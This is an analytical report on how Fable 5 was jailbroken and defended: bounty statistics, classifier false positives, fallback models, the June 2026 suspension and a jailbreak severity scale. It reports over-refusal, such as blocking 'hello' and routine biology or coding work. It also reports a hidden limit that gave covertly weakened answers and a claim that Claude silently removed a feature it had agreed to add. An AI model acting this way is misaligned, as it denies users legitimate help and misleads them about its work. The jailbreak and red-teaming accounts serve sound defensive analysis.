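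Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It didn't get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got one by combining Fable's help with a weaker model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable. Even if that is right, the finding shows a limit of layered defence, because a developer's safeguards don't cover what a user does with another company's model.

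These results are hard to compare with OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is for the model alone against a fixed set of attacks, while Anthropic's automated attacker faced Fable 5's classifiers and could change its approach after each block. Astra's full service should stop more of those fixed attacks than the model does alone, but an attacker who could adapt would probably get more through. It is unclear how Gemini 4 would perform on either company's tests.

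### What a test that finds nothing can show

A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. If the chance were exactly 3 ÷ *n*, all *n* attempts would fail only about 5% of the time.

Under this rule, the 2,000 failed submissions in Fable 5's private bounty give an upper limit of 0.15% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts lower the limit for universal jailbreaks to 0.003%, but a million such attempts could still produce 30 successes. The true rates may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests alone can't establish that.

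The rule also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. Many moderately skilled people can make a huge number of attempts without coming close to what one expert would try. For example, bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested before adding a probe, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions. Experts working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

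A test can also stop too soon. Five days into Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, hundreds of people had tried and nobody had completed it, but four people had by the seventh day.

A failed attack is therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to break a safeguard than of whether anyone can break it. It shows that particular people with particular tools did not succeed in the time they spent. The Frontier Model Forum says that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that any error is on the side of caution. Fable 5's bounties departed from this practice because testers did not get API access. The UK institute's unfinished attack was more informative than the thousand hours of failed attempts, because it gave Anthropic reason to expect that a determined expert team might get past the safeguards.

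## Blocking harmless requests to stop harmful ones

Anthropic expected some attackers to get past Fable 5's classifiers, so it set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as those it considered dangerous, because a few of the former might not be harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

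The size of the margin depends on the classifier's threshold for blocking. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker may find a wording that slightly lowers a request's score, but the requests just above the threshold are mostly harmless. To get help with something dangerous, the attacker has to lower the score much more.

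### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones:

share of blocks that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

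The table compares this with two other settings. All the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 1 | About 10,000 | 1% |
| Higher threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| Better classifier: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1 | About 1,000 | 9% |

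Going from the higher threshold to the low one stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. If each mistaken block wastes five minutes, people lose about 83 hours for each extra harmful request stopped. Most people would accept losing that much time to prevent a ransomware attack on a hospital, but not to withhold information an attacker could find with a search engine. A low share of correct blocks therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer chose the wrong threshold.

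The result also depends on which requests the classifier examines. If all 100 harmful requests were among 10,000 about computer security, and the classifier judged only those 10,000 with the same accuracy, it would block 99 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, so half of its blocks would be right. This is one reason to run a first check that uses little compute and passes on only the relevant traffic. But a security professional's ordinary requests look much more like an attack than a request for a recipe does, so the classifier would probably misjudge a larger share of those 10,000 requests than of the other 990,000.

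### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

After Fable 5 returned from its suspension, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Turning a software flaw into a working exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
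| Low-risk dual use | Checking which services an organisation's public servers offer | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Defenders have some use for almost everything in the table. For example, security teams practise hiding from antivirus software to learn whether they would notice an intruder doing it. Anthropic prohibits help with this because it would benefit attackers much more than defenders. Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate depends on who is asking and whether the target's owner has agreed, and a classifier can't determine either from the text.

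Anthropic doesn't consider low-risk dual use very concerning. It blocks some of these requests because some high-risk requests look nearly the same, and a classifier that allowed every low-risk request would also let some high-risk ones through. For example, Anthropic counts searching for flaws as low-risk if other models or tools could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. But when a programmer asks Fable to check a file, nobody knows yet whether the file contains an obvious mistake or one that only a top expert would spot.

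This boundary also moves as other developers catch up. In six months, several models may be able to find a flaw that only Fable can find today. Anthropic can then let Fable look for it without giving attackers a new capability.

### Falling back to an older model

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request usually falls back to a less capable model, which answers instead. When Fable 5 launched in June, that model was always Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* now lists Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and AI development, and still lists Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. The apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

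A fallback is more useful than a refusal, but it can disrupt more than one answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything the model remembers about the user, so a programmer who asks a harmless question could be moved from Fable to Opus because of something in an attached document.

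Businesses that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves, or a blocked request just stops. They may also pay for requests blocked by mistake, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that point. Anthropic says that, as of September, false positives were least common in the categories where it charges.

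Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users could meet them far more often than others. If biologists and security workers accounted for 3% of sessions and met a fallback in 80% of them, while everyone else met one in 1% of theirs, the overall rate would be about 3.4%, even though the model would be nearly useless to the first group for their main work.

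The burden probably fell roughly this way, since Anthropic deliberately blocked most biology and chemistry requests. *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes complaints about blocked requests to edit a security architect's résumé and to work on laboratory management software. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, complained that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. Another user reported being blocked after typing only "hello!". That last block is hard to justify as caution, but these anecdotes can't establish how often each kind of mistake happened.

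*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a more disruptive interruption. Patro maintains Salmon, a program that estimates gene activity from RNA data, and wanted to rewrite it from C++ into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. Earlier Opus models had handled similar jobs fairly smoothly. Patro spent some time writing detailed instructions and a testing plan, but Fable's safeguards flagged the request immediately. Anthropic classifies translating code into a more secure language as benign. The request may instead have set off the biology classifier because Salmon analyzes RNA data, but it is unclear which classifier was responsible.

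A rate for each field would be more informative than the overall average. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes one way to measure this, by asking Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from different academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. Its pseudonymous author cautions that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to when they were measured. Exam questions are also much shorter than real research tasks, so the classifier has fewer chances to flag them.

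A notice that the model has been switched helps only if people see it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. In July, many users thought that Fable 5 had come back from its suspension less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that outside testing found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

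### The limit that users could not see

Users could see the cybersecurity and biology fallbacks from the first day, but at launch Anthropic hid a limit on help with building frontier AI models, such as designing the infrastructure for training them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that someone who asked for this kind of help could receive a deliberately weakened answer with no sign of the limit. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

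The company disclosed the limit in its 319-page system card, which listed three possible techniques: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity while it worked, or altering its behaviour with a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic hid the limit because attackers can test a visible safeguard repeatedly to learn where its boundary is. Making a visible safeguard robust enough to withstand this takes time. In a statement quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner with very few false positives.

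But hiding a safeguard makes each false positive worse. A researcher who sees a fallback can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend a week building on it or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. Users also couldn't check whether false positives really were rare, because they had no way to recognise one.

The backlash began within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "anti-science". Some critics objected to the limit itself as well as the secrecy. *Behold Mythos!* compares the limit to Microsoft forbidding people to use Windows to write competing software. The comparison is partly apt because Anthropic kept using its best model for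 its own research. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others using Fable to develop frontier models.

By 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other restricted areas, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. On 11 June, it replaced the description of the hidden limit in its system card.

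The dispute returned in November, after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Developer Pietro Schirano claimed that Claude models tried to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage". Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that the company didn't degrade answers about AI research when it served them, Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. But during training, Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills, including writing low-level code for AI chips, to about the level of Opus 5.5.

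When training has left the model worse at a task, the model isn't concealing a better answer that it could have given, as it was under the limit in June. The result can look similar to a user, though, because no classifier blocks the request and so no fallback notice appears. Anthropic would need to tell users about such gaps in advance.

Arbus thought some of the other complaints arose instead because Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. In one disputed case, the founder of a dating company said Claude had agreed to add a racial preference filter, then removed it without telling him or her. Many people would object to such a filter, but Claude could have refused openly. Anthropic says it is working to reduce this behaviour and does not train Claude to sabotage work.

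### Rewriting the biology classifier

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests connected with biological weapons, and the company was no longer confident that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than specialised protein models. This ability is useful for gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into cells, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

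Harmful and beneficial biology can involve the same steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could reliably separate such work from an attempt to cause harm, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked.

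Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments on the changes, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

Anthropic began introducing the new classifier on 6 August. In the company's tests, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could help people understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and study biology, and it could give doctors more help with clinical tasks. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

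An 85% fall could come from a better classifier, a higher threshold or both. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which is plausible given the changes to its rules and training. But the company didn't say how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from accepting more risk.

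In the earlier example with 1,000,000 requests, an 85% cut would reduce the number of harmless requests blocked from about 10,000 to 1,500. If the classifier continued to catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones, about 94% of the requests it blocked would still be harmless.

### Cybersecurity blocks since July

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new, stricter cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Anthropic then used narrower safeguards for Opus 5, a less capable model. Cybersecurity requests trigger a fallback less often in Opus 5 than in Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

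Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, is allowed to search for flaws in source code, the code programmers write. Its classifiers still block searches in compiled programs, the version computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule also blocks some legitimate users, such as a hospital that wants to check a program whose maker won't share the source code, but it is easier to apply than guessing how hard a flaw will be to find.

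To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, though more than the classifiers on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In a separate test, they also caught essentially all the harmful examples. These results are better evidence of a real improvement than the biology figure because they cover both harmless requests that were blocked and harmful ones that were missed. They still depend on Anthropic's own examples and on a language model correctly identifying the defensive sessions.

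Sonnet 5's classifiers blocked less of the defensive work, but they also let through some of the searches in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop.

The cybersecurity safeguards still lowered performance somewhat on tasks unrelated to security. Paddo reports that they caused Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done by typing commands to a computer. The two models have identical weights, so the gap is a fairly direct measure of the safeguards' effect on that test. Paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, which suggests that a fallback can still give an attacker some help. Anthropic responds that this help is no better than what Opus 4.8 already offers.

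*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. On its help page, Anthropic still tells users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work, even for routine tasks.

OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra also stop some legitimate defensive work by teams outside Daybreak Blue. Astra's completion rates for exploit requests can't show whether OpenAI blocks more harmless requests than Anthropic does, because they cover one risky kind of task, while Anthropic's 5% figure covers all kinds of sessions.

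### Release early or wait?

Anthropic argues that broad blocks let most people start using Fable 5 weeks or months earlier. The improved biology classifier arrived about two months after launch, so waiting for it would have delayed the release by roughly that long. The delay would also have affected programmers, lawyers and accountants, few of whom would have asked about viruses.

Mowshowitz makes the same case from the user's side in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Anthropic had held Fable back, people would have kept using Opus for everything rather than receiving an unrestricted Fable, so falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions is an improvement. This argument is strong for most users. It is weaker for a biologist who is switched to Opus in nearly every session, but even that person can choose Opus from the start and be about as well off as before.

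The argument works only if users know when they have been blocked, because then they can go back to Opus. A user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may be worse off than if Anthropic had never released Fable. The hidden limit on AI development therefore undermined Anthropic's best justification for launching early.

Early release also helps a developer find mistakes in its classifiers. Few testers would think to check whether a classifier blocks "hello", but a large public audience will find that kind of mistake within hours. A developer that waited for precise classifiers might wait a long time and still launch with many such faults.

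One argument for waiting is that some harmful requests still get through. A wide margin makes a successful attack less likely, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch, and the release let real attackers try. With more time, Anthropic might have built classifiers that were both more precise and harder to beat. It also had commercial reasons not to wait. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch.

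Another objection is that a developer may feel less urgency about fixing its mistakes once most customers are satisfied. Anthropic's record is mixed. It cut biology fallbacks sharply within two months and reduced blocks on defensive programming a month later. But in June it said it was blocking most biology requests "for the time being", and nearly six months later it still advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

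On balance, launching with broad, visible blocks was better than making everyone wait for precise ones, provided the safeguards were strong enough to justify a public release. Blocking a wider range of requests can't make up for a classifier that determined attackers can defeat.

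## Responding to a new attack: severity, speed and the Fable 5 suspension

Some attackers will eventually get past even a good classifier, and the damage then depends on how quickly the developer finds out and what it does about it. A full response has six steps:

1. Report: a user, an outside researcher or the developer's own monitoring notices an attack that works.
2. Confirm: staff repeat the attack and check that the answers came from the model in question.
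3. Rate: they judge how much harm the attack could do, and so how much disruption a fix is worth.
4. Block: they close accounts, lower a classifier's threshold, retrain it or, in the worst case, withdraw the model.
5. Check for side effects: they measure how many harmless requests the fix blocks and whether older attacks work again.
6. Tell others: they warn developers whose models may have the same weakness, and publish what they can once it is safe.

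The order can change with the severity of the jailbreak. If criminals are already using one against a power grid, the developer should block it crudely first and count the false positives later. Anthropic has promised to start on preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For a minor jailbreak, a hasty fix can do more harm to legitimate users than the jailbreak would have done.

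Speed matters most when an attack is spreading. Suppose ten people use a new jailbreak on the first day and the number doubles daily. A developer that blocks it after one day has allowed 10 person-days of misuse. After two days the total is 30, and after four days it is 150.

### Training a defence on a few examples

In rapid response, the developer watches for new jailbreaks and quickly trains a defence on the few examples it has seen. This is a more modest plan than the defence developers used to hope for, which would stop every jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Rapid Response* on six known families of jailbreak. For each family, they prepared one set of attacks of the familiar kind and one of altered versions, to imitate attackers who adapt.

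The researchers gave each defence as few as one successful attack from each family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these attacks and harmless requests to update five kinds of defence for three models (GPT-4o and two small open-weight models).

Retraining the classifier that checks prompts worked best. With one example per attack family, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% (about 240-fold) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (about 15-fold). Much of this improvement came from the imitations. The retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks on average without them, and about 1.3% with the full number.

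Simpler defences didn't generalise as well. In one, a language model wrote text patterns to filter out, much like a list of banned phrases. This method adapted to familiar attacks nearly as quickly but did much worse when the wording changed.

The best method barely increased refusals of harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it probably helped to take the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection. They also assumed that a developer could recognise successful jailbreaks by reviewing answers after users had received them. That is harder if the developer stores nothing, and harder still if the attacker uses a jailbreak only once and tells no one about it.

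Rapid response also depends on early failures causing little harm. If a criminal needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, a fix on the second day prevents most of the harm, but it comes too late if one answer is enough.

Later studies support the basic idea, with some warnings. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that existing classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind they had not seen in training. Its own system learned to stop all of them after a median of two updates. But updating a classifier can make it forget some of what it learned before. When tested on its original material, the updated system scored 85% on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, and a standard classifier updated the same way scored 80%.

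*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in commercial use at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Its staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 training conversations (half of them harmless), retrain a small classifier and test it. This takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

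The agents spend much of their effort writing harmless examples. To teach the classifier about gambling, for example, they write requests for help with quitting as well as requests for help with a bet, so that it can't pass the test by blocking the whole subject. What the system learns to block also depends on how the company defines harm. One of the three new categories of harm that Ming and colleagues tested was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, and a system that can block a new jailbreak within a day can also be used to block political opinions at the same speed.

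Fixing one kind of misuse may do little for others. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study by the non-profit FAR.AI, counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. With expert guidance, it found ten such jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

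### The first claim against Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that the model had been "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained general information anyone could find. The first claim is plausible, since blocked requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also said Pliny had bypassed only the model's own refusals, not the separate classifiers, and that a review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

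The two sides disagreed partly over the meaning of "jailbreak". Anthropic lists refusal training among its safeguards, so by the usual definition a prompt that defeats it is a jailbreak, even if the result is harmless. "An unimportant jailbreak" would have been more accurate than "not a jailbreak", but in June the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

### The order of 12 June

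That week, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

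There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including many of Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the US. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

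The 90-minute deadline left little time for a repair. Even Sangfor's automated system needs most of a day to retrain a small classifier. Anthropic could perhaps have lowered a classifier's threshold within 90 minutes, but it would have had to guess which requests worried the government.

### Why the government acted

The administration's main reason was the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found it. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Officials had also asked the NSA for its opinion. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the agency believed it was possible to strip away Fable 5's safeguards.

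Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reports that the government had told Anthropic the launch would be the first test of the executive order signed a week earlier. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly true. Anthropic did tell officials that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same, and an official who wanted the model withdrawn could easily have taken that as a refusal.

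The order also covered Mythos 5, which a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain, because approved Mythos 5 users already had the cyber safeguards switched off. Suspicions about China may explain it better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the order to a fear that a Chinese group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 was released. They also say officials were alarmed that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company once the government asked.

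Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI services.

### What Amazon had found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company's fuller account at the end of June added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

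Anthropic then repeated the work with other models, and several found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

Anthropic was testing its own defence, but that defence has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused their first request. It complied with a second, which Moussouris considers ordinary defensive work, and the researchers then needed several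 manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested.

However, Fox Business reported that officials claimed Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos. That would have been far more serious, but no public evidence supports it. Judging by the published evidence, the technique gave attackers little or nothing new, and withdrawing the model from everyone was disproportionate. The government may have had better evidence that it kept secret, particularly about China.

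### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. The same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains.

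On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned first, to Americans only, which again suggests that the government was worried about who had access as well as about the jailbreak. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

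In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though this was still far from a perfect safeguard. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government tests.

Even if the classifier missed only one attempt in 100, a persistent attacker would probably get through eventually, though Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help them. The more important gap is that the 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic appears not to have published a figure for altered versions of it. Peng and colleagues found that a retrained classifier can do much better on familiar attacks than on altered ones.

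Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier detects the request but does not change the model's abilities. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could remove this behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier partly bore this out, as it flagged more harmless programming and debugging. Two months later Anthropic partly reversed course by allowing Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

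According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so if Anthropic's account is fair, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as a threat to national security. But praise for the safeguards as a whole doesn't show that CAISI considered the Amazon finding harmless.

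### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to rate jailbreaks, so they could not debate a particular score. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a scale it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

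The level depends on four scores:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have, and helps even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little skill or effort to turn it into an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find the technique, for example because it is already public |

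The developer adds up the scores to get a level. It can raise that level if the sum seems to understate the danger, for instance because no fix is likely soon, but it can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or famous the technique is.

Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack would be CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a harmless database attack of the sort found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

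Anthropic appears not to have published a score for the Amazon finding, although it has called the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June minor. The scores below are therefore unofficial, and apply the draft's rules to the public descriptions:

| Axis | Evidence | Unofficial score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, in old and new code | Above zero |
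| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but producing scripts took several manual steps | Low or medium |
| Discoverability | Few people knew of it at first, but Anthropic described it in outline on 12 June | High after that date |

The result is CJS-0 because a zero in the first row ends the calculation. Without that rule, the other three rows could have given a higher level to a technique with no value to attackers. But if officials were right that the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, capability gain would get the top score and the finding could be rated high or critical. The scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have narrowed it to a question both sides could test within days by giving the same tasks to other models.

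### Who sets the score

Under the draft, a developer can rate jailbreaks of its own model, and it has an incentive to rate them low because a severe rating is embarrassing, may alarm the government and obliges the company to act. The rule against lowering a score offers limited protection, because the developer also chooses the scores that go into the sum. The zero rule makes this worse, since a single judgement about capability gain can end the process. Others can easily check that judgement if the developer publishes which other models it tried and what they produced, as Anthropic did in outline for the Amazon finding.

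Critics disagree about who should do the rating instead. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a US security think tank, wants CAISI and the NSA to take in reports, reproduce the attacks and try them on models from across the industry. Resilient Cyber would give the scale to an independent standards body, and favours OWASP, a software security organisation with its own scoring system for AI flaws. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.)

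CNAS also proposes its own four axes, three of which roughly match Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute had partial success against Fable 5, more on single questions than on long tasks. A depth score would have shown that difference, but the CJS scale has no separate axis for it.

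Relying on such a score alone has risks that are already familiar in software security. Anthropic based its scale on CVSS, which the software industry has used for nearly 20 years to rate flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber recounts how US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, then moved to a method that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. A jailbreak score similarly leaves out where the model is used, although the same technique would be a minor problem in a shop's customer service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change a bank's servers.

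### A baseline that keeps rising

The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what attackers can already use, so a jailbreak's score can fall even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

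This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. There is little point in spending a week, or blocking thousands of harmless requests, to withhold something that a free tool provides. It also means that severity ratings go out of date. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about half a year. If that gap holds, an ability that makes a jailbreak severe today could be freely available by next summer.

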